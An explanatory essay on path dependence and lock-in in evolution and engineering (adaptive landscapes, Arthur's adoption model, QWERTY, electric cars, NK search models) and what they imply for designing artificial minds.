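# Path dependence and lock-in in engineering, and whether they limit the design of artificial minds

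## The claim that engineers can redesign where evolution cannot

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on how good the options are now. A country that drives on the left does so because its earlier drivers did. Lock-in is a state in which a choice persists because any one actor would lose more than they gained by leaving it. The same country is locked in, since a driver who changed sides alone would gain nothing and would probably crash. Switching cost is whatever people must rebuild, relearn or throw away to move to another design. For a country that changes sides, it would include the signs, junctions, buses and everyone's habits.

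Every organism inherits its basic plan from its ancestors. Biologists have often contrasted this with engineering, where a designer can start from scratch, and writers on artificial intelligence have used the contrast to argue that a designed mind need not share the limits of the human brain. Yet engineers also work with inherited parts, tools and customers. Most large language models share a basic design, the transformer, which dates from 2017. Engineers may keep it because it is the best design available or because switching would be too expensive, and the two explanations suggest quite different futures for artificial minds.

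### How a search by small steps stops

Natural selection makes inherited variants more common when they leave more descendants. Each generation starts from the bodies of the last, and selection spreads a change only if it helps right away in an organism that already works. A change that kills the organism before it reproduces is lost, even if it could have led to a better design later.

Changes that help only in combination are therefore unlikely to evolve. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, illustrates this with an imaginary eye. If the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each depend on a separate gene, and each gene occurs independently in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 has a complete eye.

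His essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives formulas for how often and how fast a beneficial gene spreads. In a population of N, a gene whose carriers have (1 + s) times as many children as others has about a 2s chance of spreading, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone. Even a gene with a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, has only a 6% chance. If it succeeds in a population of 100,000, it takes about 768 generations. A second gene might give a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of the first. While 1% of the population carries the first gene, the second gene's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is only 0.1%. In practice the second gene has to wait until the first has become common through its own advantage.

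A row of seven designs shows the consequence. Suppose that one small mutation turns each design into its neighbour, and that the score measures how well organisms with that design reproduce. The numbers are illustrative.

| Design | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

A lineage that starts at A moves to B, then to C, and stays there. Mutants with design D appear from time to time, but they leave fewer offspring than their C relatives and die out. C is a local optimum because no small change improves it, though a better design exists further away. D and E form the valley, the worse designs that a lineage must pass through to reach a better optimum by small steps.

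If the lineage starts at E instead, both neighbours are better than E, so whether its descendants finish at C or at G depends on which mutation happens to appear first. The biologist Dawkins gives a similar example about bats, which he calls fanciful, in *Constraints on Perfection*, a chapter of his 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype*. Feathered wings might have suited bats better than wings of skin, and their ancestors might in time have produced the mutations for feathers. In his story, the mutations for skin flaps came first, and by the time any feather mutation could have appeared, the lineage was too far up the other hill to go back down.

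The image of hills comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced the metaphor of an adaptive landscape in 1932. Wright also described how genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that occurs in any finite population, can carry a lineage off its hill and into a valley that selection would have kept it out of. Dawkins suggests that alternating periods of strong and relaxed selection may get lineages across these valleys.

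### The tinkerer and the jet engine

The best-known statement of the contrast with engineering is *Evolution and Tinkering*, by the biologist Jacob (1977), who objected to the common comparison of natural selection to an engineer. An engineer, Jacob argued, works to a plan, foresees the product, and has materials and machines that exactly suit the task. A good engineer's products also come close to the best that the technology of the time allows, whereas organisms, as Darwin often pointed out, fall short of perfection.

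Jacob wrote that natural selection, if it is to be compared to anything, resembles a tinkerer, who has no definite project and makes something workable from whatever is available, such as string, bits of wood or old cardboard. Wings came from legs in this way, and part of the ear came from a piece of jaw. In his account of the lung, which he took from the biologist Ernst Mayr, every stage was useful to the fish. Certain freshwater fish lived in stagnant pools with too little oxygen. They swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus, so fish with a larger surface there did better. Pouches appeared, and selection enlarged them until they became lungs.

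Tinkerers with the same problem are also likely to arrive at different solutions. The eye of an octopus closely resembles a human eye, but its light-sensitive cells point towards the light and those of vertebrates point away from it. The human brain was Jacob's last example. He described a newer cortex, which handles thought, sitting on top of an older structure that handles emotion and bodily drives, with incomplete coordination between them. He compared the arrangement to a jet engine on an old horse cart. (Many neuroscientists have since rejected this two-storey picture of the brain, though not the general point that brains have a history.)

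People who repeat Jacob's comparison tend to omit two of its qualifications. He was describing the *good* engineer, and he measured that engineer's work against the technology of the day, so his engineer is limited by that technology even though he doesn't have to build on earlier designs. The tinkerer metaphor has also served different purposes. According to *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, an article in *Biological Theory*, Darwin used it to describe how evolution proceeds, Jacob tied it to the imperfections of organisms, and synthetic biologists later used it to promote their own projects.

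Dawkins illustrates the contrast with a thought experiment. He writes that the designers of the first jet engine began with a clean drawing board, although the real turbojet drew on older turbines and compressors. He then imagines that they had to develop it from a propeller engine by changing one nut, screw or rivet at a time. The result would be a strange contraption that might never leave the ground. To match evolution, every intermediate engine would also have to fly, and fly better than the one before.

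His favourite real case is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which runs from the brain to the larynx. In mammals it passes behind the aorta, the great artery near the heart, so in a giraffe it runs all the way down the neck and back up. The route was presumably direct in a remote ancestor with little neck. As necks lengthened, each small addition to the detour did little harm, while a new route would have required a major change in the early embryo. He explains the vertebrate retina in a similar way. Light has to cross the eye's wiring before it reaches the light-sensitive cells, and the intermediate stages on the way to a better layout would have lost out to the patched-up eye that already worked. Yudkowsky remarks in the essay *Thou Art Godshatter* that a human engineer would not have built the retina backward.

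### What writers on AI take from it

Yudkowsky applied the contrast to minds most fully. He argued that a human planner can change several things at once, add new components together in a coordinated upgrade, and make a part now because a later part will need it. Among the seven designs, the planner can go from C to G without building D or E. He expected this to change the order in which a mind develops. The human line evolved much specialised machinery first and general intelligence last, whereas a designed AI could begin as a crude but complete general system and improve from there.

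Yudkowsky wrote, "Evolution never refactors its code". Refactoring means reorganising the inside of a program without changing its behaviour. His example is the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter units of DNA specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Some units are redundant, so a cell could in principle use one for a new amino acid. But that would change the meaning of every gene containing the unit, and the organism would survive only if an enormous number of other changes happened at the same time. Yudkowsky thinks evolution cannot do this in any complex organism, although biologists know of a few lineages whose code differs slightly from the standard one.

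Yudkowsky concluded from this that the brain's older systems are badly suited to deliberate reasoning, which arrived very recently, after they had taken shape. Other kinds of mind might do better. They might have a sense for computer code as people have one for colour, inspect and alter their own workings at a low level, or simply absorb more hardware. He also listed advantages of the human brain, among them that evolution had probably put more cumulative design work into its lower levels than any programming team could. In a mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky (2006) said that many of his opinions had changed since the paper, though he still thought it a decent hypothesis about how human general intelligence evolved.

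A later essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, also on Read the Sequences, extends the argument. It argues that science and writing have changed what people can do, but people have made all this progress without being able to change the structure of their brains. An AI with full access to its own design could change every part of itself, including the part that does the redesigning.

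The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by a somewhat different argument. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he argues that minor differences in brain volume and wiring between humans and other apes had major consequences. Machines will allow far greater changes in computing resources and architecture, so he thinks the consequences will probably be more profound. His argument depends on the range of possible machines being much wider than that of biological brains, not on the brain being at a local optimum. Part of that difference is hardware speed, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the book, gives a factor of ten million for the components.

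Bostrom has also used evolution to argue that engineers can match the brain, which is a separate question from whether they can escape its limits. Blind evolution produced human-level intelligence at least once, so, in a passage quoted by organism.earth, he expects evolutionary programs guided by a programmer to do the same far more efficiently. This argument has a known weakness, which is that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however improbable that was. *How hard is artificial intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this objection and concludes that it can be answered wholly or partly, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence.

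Bostrom's clearest remark on path dependence is a joke from his *Science AMA series*, a public question-and-answer session. He says humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilization, and that they filled the niche because they got there first.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, is more cautious. He says the designers of an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, can use any algorithm that works, whether or not a brain could run it. The brain's methods suit the constraints of biology and may be inefficient on a computer. A digital mind could also replace its algorithms with better ones and design new specialised modules for itself. To show how much algorithms can matter, he cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved 43-million-fold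 between 1988 and 2003, about 1,000-fold from hardware and about 43,000-fold from better algorithms. But he says most of the advantages he lists depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improvement could be slow.

### The argument in premises

The shared reasoning comes down to this:

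1. Evolution improves organisms by small inherited changes, each of which must leave a working organism, and so it stops at local optima.
2. Engineers can leave local optima, because they can plan ahead, change many parts at once and start again from a blank sheet.
3. Therefore the limits that hold evolved brains do not hold the minds that engineers design.

Yudkowsky comes closest to asserting the whole claim. Bostrom and Sotala reach the same conclusion mostly for other reasons, such as speed, memory and the ease of copying software.

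The conclusion follows from the premises only if two further assumptions hold. The first is that the brain's important limits exist because evolution got stuck at a local optimum, rather than because of, say, the energy a body can spare or the physics of thinking in any medium. The second is that people who build minds have the same freedom as the engineer in premise 2. A designer at a drawing board has only the design to consider, but a company that builds AI systems also has chips, software, trained staff, customers and a budget, each of which may favor small changes to what it already has.

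For engineers, a valley is often a switching cost, meaning the period when the new design performs worse than the old one, or needs money and work before it performs at all. Lock-in and local optima can still occur separately. A lone inventor with no users may be stuck at a local optimum, without any lock-in, because she tries only small variations. An industry may be locked in even though it knows of a better design one small step away, because the first firm to move would lose its suppliers.

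### Permanent limit, delay or extra cost

A "stuck" design can be one that will never reach a better form, one that will reach it late, or one that works but uses more resources than it should. The conclusion about artificial minds depends on which of these is meant.

The strongest claim, that a limit is permanent, is also the hardest to establish. Dawkins discusses the example of butterflies in the tropical American rainforest, where some groups of species each share one of six warning patterns, so a bird that learns to avoid one species avoids the others in its group. The biologist John Turner argued that once two patterns differ by more than a single mutation can bridge, the groups "will coexist indefinitely". But he also described an insect species that has switched from one group's pattern to another's in southern Europe while keeping the old one elsewhere, so for that species the barrier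 was only temporary.

Delay can still do lasting damage. In Dawkins's story of the bat, feather mutations need only be slow (a "quantitative brake"), not impossible, for a rival design to gain ground.

The giraffe's larynx works, but the animal has to grow and maintain a length of nerve that a fresh design would not need. Waste like this can persist for millions of years without limiting what the animal can do.

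Statement 3 has different implications depending on which of these positions the brain is in. If the brain's limits are permanent for evolution, engineers could build minds that no evolved lineage would ever reach. If the limits only delay evolution, engineers would reach the same designs sooner. If they only make the brain use extra resources, engineers could match it with fewer, and there are rough figures for this last case. Sotala reports estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second for running a faithful copy of a human brain in real time, and cites figures of 10^11 and 10^14 for a mind of any workable design. These are guesses by different people using different methods, and two date from the 1990s, so the gap shows little more than how much computation some writers hoped to save.

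The same three meanings apply to engineers. One successful departure from a dominant design shows that engineers were not permanently locked into it, but not how many years the departure took or how much everyone paid in the meantime.

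## How growing adoption can fix an early choice

Unlike a lineage stuck at a local optimum, a technology can persist because many people have already chosen it, which often makes it more useful to the next person. Economists call this increasing returns. W. Brian Arthur (1983) showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* how increasing returns can turn a few early choices into a lasting standard. The idea met resistance, and publication took six years and 14 rewrites, according to IIASA, the research institute near Vienna that issued his working paper.

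A technology can gain value from use in several ways. Makers learn from experience, as when supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once actual designs were flying. Users benefit when others have the same thing, because training and compatible products become easier to find. In AI, chips and software tuned to the standard design have a similar effect. Other technologies lose value as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive because the suitable dam sites run out.

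### Two kinds of adopter in random order

In Arthur's model, many people use an outmoded machine. When a machine wears out, its owner must immediately and permanently replace it with one of two new technologies, A or B. Owners know what each technology is worth to them that day and ignore what later people may do. Half of them, type R, prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. They choose in random order.

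Suppose each person initially values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.2 to its value for everyone.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.2 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.2 × earlier adopters of B |
| Type S | 8 + 0.2 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.2 × earlier adopters of B |

An S-type chooses A over B once A's lead in adopters outweighs B's initial 2-point advantage. Each adopter adds 0.2 points, so if ties go to the first preference, this takes a lead of 11. Likewise, an R-type chooses B once B is 11 ahead. Until one technology is that far ahead, every R-type takes A and every S-type takes B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each new adopter, as if by coin toss. Once either technology is 11 ahead, everyone chooses it and its lead can only grow.

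A fair coin-toss walk takes k² steps on average to get k steps from where it started, so the market stays open for 121 adoptions on average before one type gains the deciding lead of 11. Single runs vary a lot: in about one in a thousand, the first 11 arrivals are all of the same type, while about one in fifty is still undecided after 400 adoptions. Weaker feedback keeps the market open much longer. In a survey of path dependence, the economic historian Douglas Puffert describes a version with the same starting values in which each adoption adds only 0.1. The deciding lead is then 21, and the average wait is 441 adoptions.

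Without feedback from earlier adoptions, the market never locks in to one technology. After 10,000 adoptions, one technology would typically lead by about 100, giving it a 50.5% share.

### Four consequences

One of the four conclusions Arthur drew from models of this kind is that the outcome is unpredictable. An economist who knows every value in the table can predict that a single technology will take the whole market, but in this example has only an even chance of predicting which one.

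The outcome also depends on what Arthur called small events, which are circumstances too fine for the observer to know about. Here they are the order in which people's old machines wear out. Two histories with the same people and technologies can end in opposite ways, and economists call such a process non-ergodic. If each adoption instead made a technology less attractive, people would switch to whichever option was behind, and almost any order of arrival would end in an even split.

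The market is also inflexible, because a small tax or subsidy cannot reopen it once it has closed. When A is 11 ahead, a payment of just over 0.2 would bring the next S-type back to B. When A is 100 ahead, the payment would have to exceed 18, which is more than B was worth to anyone at the start. Arthur therefore thought that a government with a clear favourite should act early. He also warned that subsidies meant to balance two such technologies put policy on a "razor-edge", because a small payment has no effect and a large one drives out the leader.

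Finally, the result may be inefficient, meaning that people end up with a technology that serves them worse than the other would have. The worked example doesn't show this, because the S-types are as disappointed if A wins as the R-types would be if B won, and the total is the same either way.

These results hold for more than two technologies and for unequal numbers of each type of buyer. They can fail if the gains from adoption level off, and the two technologies may then share the market. Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that lock-in can get worse when buyers have rational expectations about other people's future choices.

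### A better option that starts behind

Arthur used a second case, which Puffert reproduces, to show inefficiency. In this case everyone has the same preferences, but B improves three times as fast with use as A.

| Earlier adopters of that technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and takes A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, since nobody has used B, and also takes A, as does everyone after that. Each person chooses sensibly, yet a hundred adopters receive 1,495 in total from A and would have received 1,885 from B. Neither chance nor the order of arrival affects the outcome, so this is lock-in without path dependence. It resembles the valley that stopped the lineage at C, because B becomes the better choice only after about twenty people have taken it and each done worse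 than they would have with A.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that somebody would have a reason to pay early adopters to choose B. A firm that owned B would have to pay the first adopter 6, the second 5.7, and so on down to 0.3 for the twentieth, or 63 in all. After that, B would be worth at least as much as an unused A. By the ninetieth adoption, it would be worth about 21 more per customer, so the firm could charge enough to recover its outlay many times over.

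Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology. The firm would also have to know, before anybody had used B, how fast it would improve. Puffert stresses in reply that the cases that interest historians typically involve people who could not have foreseen the payoffs.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis sorted path dependence into three degrees by the harm it does. In first-degree path dependence, history determines the outcome but nobody is worse off overall, as with driving on the left or on the right. In second-degree path dependence, people end up with a worse outcome than they could have had, but either nobody could have known at the time or switching now would lose more than it gained. Third-degree path dependence is an error that people could have avoided, or could still correct with a net gain but haven't.

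Only a third-degree case is an error that can be fixed. In a second-degree case, switching would cost more than it was worth, so the outcome that looks inferior is the best one still available. Liebowitz and Margolis thought third-degree cases were very unlikely to last, because anyone who noticed one could profit by ending it, and they said nobody had demonstrated an example.

Economists who want to know whether markets fail have good reason to care only about third-degree path dependence. But a designer who asks what machines could have been like also has to count the second degree, which includes most lock-in, because a better design is still out of reach if nobody can profitably switch to it.

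### The keyboard and the reactor

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the test case for lock-in. In the early 1870s most typewriters had their keys in alphabetical order. Christopher Sholes found that this made the type bars of his machine jam, so he rearranged the letters to bring the bars up from different directions. The mechanism that jammed soon went out of use, but the arrangement survived. As Puffert recounts, David argues that this was because schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing first on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and beginners learned the keyboard that offices had. August Dvorak's rival layout of the 1930s gained only a small following.

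Arthur repeated a report that Dvorak's keyboard was 35% faster than QWERTY. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis traced the most dramatic claims to dubious experiments and cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The design expert Donald Norman later estimated about 10%. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that retraining typists could never pay for itself, and Puffert, who generally sides with David, accepts this.

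"The Fable of the Keys" did not answer David's account of how QWERTY won. It said that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any had done so while the standard was being settled. So it is likely, though not proven, that early events determined which keyboard won, and the loss from that choice is small. QWERTY is at most a case of second-degree path dependence, and a weak basis for claiming that markets get stuck with seriously inferior technology.

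Most civilian nuclear reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as their coolant. Cowan argued in 1990 that this design won because engineers had already developed it for submarines, and that during the Cold War the political value of showing a peaceful use for nuclear technology outweighed the search for the most efficient reactor. Each plant then added to engineers' experience, which made the same design the rational choice for the next one. Cowan thought there were sound scientific reasons to believe that other designs might have been better with equal development.

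No measurement can confirm or refute Cowan's claim about rival reactors "with equal development", because nobody has given a rival the same decades of construction and operation. The Dvorak keyboard is easier to test. Anyone can build one and time a typist on it, which is how researchers reduced the 35% figure. The same feedback that locks in a technology also prevents people from finding out how good the alternative would have been.

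British railways kept using very small coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century, long after larger ones had become practical. The historian Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, calculated that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society as a whole. But collieries owned many of the wagons, the law required the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings would have come only after most of the old wagons had gone. The old wagons were replaced after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries following the Second World War. This looks like third-degree path dependence, unless changing the ownership rules earlier would have cost more than it saved, which Scott did not examine.

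### Markets in the laboratory

Because history can't be rerun, Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, studied the question in a laboratory, where experimenters decide which option is worse and how long a head start it gets. Participants played in groups of four, with two players of each type, like buyers and sellers. In each round, every player chose a platform and paid its access fee. Players earned more when more of the opposite type chose the same platform, and usually less when the other player of their own type did. Only one platform was available for the first five rounds. A second then opened, and players chose freely between the two for ten more rounds.

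In an experiment by Hossain and Morgan, groups of four players chose between two platforms. In one version, each player earned 9 points a round after fees when all four used the better platform and 7 when all four used the worse one. A player who switched from the worse platform while the others stayed would earn only 1, so no one gained by switching alone. Groups that began on the worse platform still left it before long. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes Hossain and Morgan's report that in sixty runs their players never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a head start.

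A 2010 summary from Hossain's university, HKUST, went further and claimed that the market always goes to the superior platform, but later work contradicts that. In *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014), Heggedal and Helland first repeated the experiment in Oslo and got the same result, with groups almost always together on the better platform by the end. They then raised a single payoff. A player who was the only one of their type on the worse platform, with both players of the other type, would earn 24 instead of 13, like a seller with two buyers to herself. In theory this should not have changed the outcome, because the other seller has every reason to follow and the arrangement cannot last. Yet the better platform's share fell below 30% over the last ten rounds of that version.

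Heggedal and Helland found that players tended to repeat whatever had paid them well before, and that occasional high payoffs kept drawing them back. They also found that an early monopoly for the worse platform did lasting harm, lowering the chance of a player choosing the better platform by about 11 percentage points in the altered game. But they point out that these were not QWERTY outcomes, because the groups never settled on the worse platform and more than a quarter of the players changed their choice from one round to the next.

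Neither experiment closely matches Arthur's model. His adopters choose once and keep what they bought, and the technology improves as more people use it. The laboratory players chose again every round, with nothing to relearn or throw away, and the platforms never improved. Bozzo (2009) made part of this objection on the economics blog Angry Bear, writing that the payoffs rule out learning by doing and that it would be easy to set payoffs like Arthur's that lead quickly to lock-in. The experiments therefore show that four people who can see all the payoffs will often coordinate to leave a bad convention when switching is easy, but not what happens when switching is hard.

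### Petrol and electric cars

Switching from petrol cars is expensive, but drivers have begun to do it. In 1900 steam and electric cars led the American market, according to an economic history article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Engineers had decades of experience with steam engines, and electric trolleys were already running. Arthur argued that petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than steam cars and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. He thought steam might have been the better choice if it had been properly developed. But American manufacturers had largely dropped steam by 1904, before mass production could have given petrol cars much of an advantage.

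Whatever made petrol win, filling stations, repair shops, refineries and tax systems grew up around it afterwards. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argued that technology and institutions had developed together in a way that kept industrial economies on fossil fuels, even where cleaner technologies seemed to have economic advantages.

The lock-in is now partly undone. Electric cars made up 25% of new cars sold worldwide in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). About a third of these were plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. The share was close to 55% in China, 28% in Europe, about 10% in the United States and about 97% in Norway. The agency's mid-year update, *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026), raised the expected world share for 2026 to 29%, with over 60% in China. More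 recently, *Elektroautos erreichen weltweit 31 Prozent Marktanteil, Europa treibt Wachstum* (2026), on the German trade site ecomento, reported a worldwide share of 31%, using data compiled by an Australian bank.

In Arthur's model, the leader's advantage only grows, and a market that locks in stays locked in. Electric cars escaped lock-in because of changes in conditions that the model holds fixed. Batteries improved through their use in phones and laptops, so electric cars gained from adoption outside the car market. Governments also gave substantial support. Norway exempted battery cars from purchase tax, China offered up to 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) to people who replaced an old car with an electric one, and the European Union set emission limits that pushed manufacturers to sell electric cars.

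Electric car sales often drop when subsidies end. In the United States, sales in the last quarter of 2025, just after federal tax credits ended, were 45% lower than a year earlier, though some buyers had hurried to beat the deadline. The decline had not reversed a year after the credits ended. According to ecomento, the fully electric share was 6.4% in the third quarter of 2026, down from more than 10% a year earlier. New Zealand's sales fell by 70% in 2024 after the government withdrew its discount. In those countries the market had not yet tipped, and buyers who lost the subsidy went back to what the existing network favoured.

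The switch to electric cars is also slow. Only about 5% of the cars on the world's roads were electric at the end of 2025, because people keep a car for many years. In the IEA's exploratory scenarios, electric cars make up around 50% of sales in 2035. Norway plans to end its tax exemption completely in 2028, which will test whether a market that is almost entirely electric can stay that way without it.

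## How engineers search among possible designs

Engineers can fail to find a better design even when no existing market constrains them. The risk depends on how they search and how strongly the parts of a design affect one another.

### Parts that depend on each other

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model expresses that dependence as a number. A design has N parts, and the value of each part depends on K others. In biological simulations such as *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021), the parts are sites in a genome. In the simplest version, each part takes one of two forms, 0 or 1. For each part, the model assigns a random value to every combination of that part's form and the forms of the K parts that affect it. A design's score is the average of its parts' values. Management researchers later borrowed the model to study how organisations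 make decisions, as *The Value of Moderate Obsession* recounts.

Suppose the designer of a wooden aircraft is considering a more powerful engine, a metal frame and thinner wings. Each design in the table has three digits, one for each change in that order, and a 1 means the change is made. For example, 110 has the new engine and the metal frame but the old wings. The scores are invented.

| Design | What has changed | Score |
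|---|---|---|
| 000 | nothing | 6 |
| 100 | engine | 5 |
| 010 | frame | 4 |
| 001 | wings | 5 |
| 110 | engine and frame | 7 |
| 101 | engine and wings | 4 |
| 011 | frame and wings | 6 |
| 111 | all three | 9 |

Each change by itself makes the aircraft worse. The powerful engine shakes the wooden frame, thin wings are too weak for that frame, and the metal frame only adds weight. With a metal frame, though, the new engine adds 3 points instead of subtracting 1.

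A designer who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never leave 000, which scores 6, because its neighbours score 5, 4 and 5. Trying two changes at once means testing three more designs, one of which is 110, with a score of 7. Changing the wings then gives 111, which scores 9. A designer who starts at 100 can improve it either by adding the metal frame, which leads on to 111, or by going back to the old engine, which leads to 000 and no further.

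In this example the value of each part depends on at most one other part, so K is 1. If K were 0, the designer could choose each part separately, and three tests would be enough to find the best aircraft. As K rises, a change to one part alters the value of more of the others. The landscape is most rugged when K reaches its maximum of N − 1, because any change then gives every part a new random value, so a design's score doesn't help predict the scores of its neighbours.

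Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, worked out what happens to a search by small steps at this extreme. A design with N parts has N neighbours, and the chance that it beats all of them is 1/(N + 1). With 100 parts, one design in 101 is a local optimum, so there are about 10^28 local optima. A designer who starts from the worst design and takes the first improvement found each time makes fewer than seven improvements on average before getting stuck. A designer who compares all 100 neighbours each time and takes the best makes fewer than two on average.

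The starting point also limits where a search can end. Kauffman and Levin consider a protein 64 amino acids long, with 20 possible amino acids at each position. If each sequence's fitness is assigned at random, there are about 10^80 local optima, and a search starting from the least fit sequence could reach at most about 10^15 of them.

Most real landscapes are less chaotic because designs that differ in one part usually perform similarly, so searches on them usually last longer before they stop.

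### The price of larger steps

The aircraft designer escaped by changing two parts at once, which took only three extra tests. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts.

| Parts changed at once | Designs to test, out of 100 parts | Share of designs that remain a dead end on a fully random landscape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 1 in 5,051 |
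| 3 | 161,700 | 1 in 166,751 |

The last column assumes that the designer also tests every smaller change. Larger steps remove traps, but the number of tests rises as fast as the number of traps falls. Changing ten parts at once would give about 17 trillion designs.

Since nobody can test that many, a designer who wants to try designs very different from the present one has to sample. Kauffman and Levin asked how often such random long jumps succeed. If the present design is better than half of all designs, a random alternative beats it half the time, so the first success takes about two trials. On average the new design ranks halfway between the old one and the very best, so a quarter of designs beat it and the next success takes about four trials. The expected wait doubles after every success, and the tenth success takes about a thousand trials.

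Their argument applies whenever the landscape is rugged enough, and the jumps long enough, that the landing place is unrelated to the starting place. They tested it on simulated networks of 50 and 100 genes that switch each other on and off, rewiring half the connections at each step, and the waits between improvements closely matched the formula. They also tested it on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Random rearrangements produced about 0.8 improvements each time the number of rounds doubled, while the formula predicts one.

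Kauffman and Levin also used the salesman problem to compare step sizes. When each trial swapped one pair of cities, improvements came quickly but stopped after about 60. With two or three swaps per trial, improvements continued. They came more slowly with four swaps than with three, and more slowly still when the cities were rearranged at random. Kauffman and Levin's explanation is that a long jump throws away what the search has already achieved. This favors smaller changes once the search has found a good solution.

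Long jumps also helped less in larger systems. In the simulations, a randomly wired gene network matched about half of a target pattern. After 100 rounds of long jumps, the best networks of 20 genes matched 88% of it, those of 50 genes 77%, and those of 100 genes 67%. If engineering works the same way, designers who try to improve a complicated machine by random long jumps will end up with one close to the average of its kind.

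### When to search far and when near

Kauffman and Levin concluded that an efficient search ignores the local terrain at first and uses it later. They thought technologies would follow the same course, and gave the bicycle as an example. Soon after the first crude bicycle, people could easily think of many ways to improve it. As bicycles got better, radical improvements became hard to make, and eventually even minor ones did.

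A small calculation shows why the best distance to search from the present design changes. Suppose designs are scored from 0 to 10. A far trial draws a completely new design, with every score equally likely. A near trial alters the present design and is equally likely to raise or lower its score by 1. The designer keeps the old design if the trial scores lower.

| Present score | Average gain from a far trial | Average gain from a near trial |
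|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Far trials are the better choice up to a score of about 6.8. If a far trial costs twice as much as a near one, perhaps because it needs new tools, the switch to near trials comes at about 5.5. A designer who follows this rule is sensible to search only nearby after the switch, but may still end up with a design much worse than the best one.

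Earlier models had usually assumed that a firm draws new technologies at random from a fixed pool, regardless of the technology it already uses. In *Optimal search on a technology landscape*, Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (2000) instead measured the distance between technologies and made the firm pay for its search. The firm gives each possible technology a reservation price, which is roughly how good its present technology must be before trying the other one is no longer worthwhile. They found that a firm with a poor or average technology should search far away, while one that has already made improvements should search close to what it has. They also sought a patent on the procedure, *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape*, whose first claim covers working out the best distance from a current production recipe and searching there.

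An established industry that follows this rule can look stuck even when its engineers are choosing well. The rule also implies that engineers should return to long-distance search when conditions change. Kauffman and Levin noted that if a change in the environment alters the ranking of designs enough, a design that had been near the top becomes average again, and it becomes worthwhile to try very different designs.

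### Making the search less blind

In these models the searcher knows nothing about a design before trying it. Engineers usually know something, and they can also choose how rugged their landscape is. A modular design has a low K because its parts affect each other little. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* describes how Sony built a library of interchangeable components for the Walkman and then brought out new models faster than its competitors could follow.

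Modular designs sacrifice some performance, because parts made to fit many systems cannot take full advantage of each other. Sun built its workstations with modular microprocessors, and for years they were slower than those of its rival Apollo, whose customised designs linked parts more tightly. Sun eventually overtook Apollo, which found it hard to keep up its pace of innovation. A type of design with lower potential performance may therefore win if engineers can improve it faster.

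When the parts of a design interact, engineers can make each trial easier. Thomas Edison's laboratory tried about a thousand combinations of filament, vacuum, voltage and bulb shape for the electric light, using a simple test of how long the bulb stayed lit. Computer simulation also makes trials easier, because engineers can test designs that nobody has built. In the 1980s, engineers could not work out by hand how a larger cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) would affect the speed of complicated programs. Five companies and universities simulated the effects while developing RISC processors, which use a reduced set of instructions. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, this work raised the yearly improvement in microprocessors from 35% to 55%.

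Faster tests extend a search less than one might expect. Suppose a design has 100 parts, each with one alternative, and each test takes a day. A year is enough to test all the one-part changes but only a small fraction of the two-part changes. If a simulation cuts the test to one second, making it 86,400 times faster, a year is enough to test every change of up to four parts, but the five-part changes alone would take more than two years.

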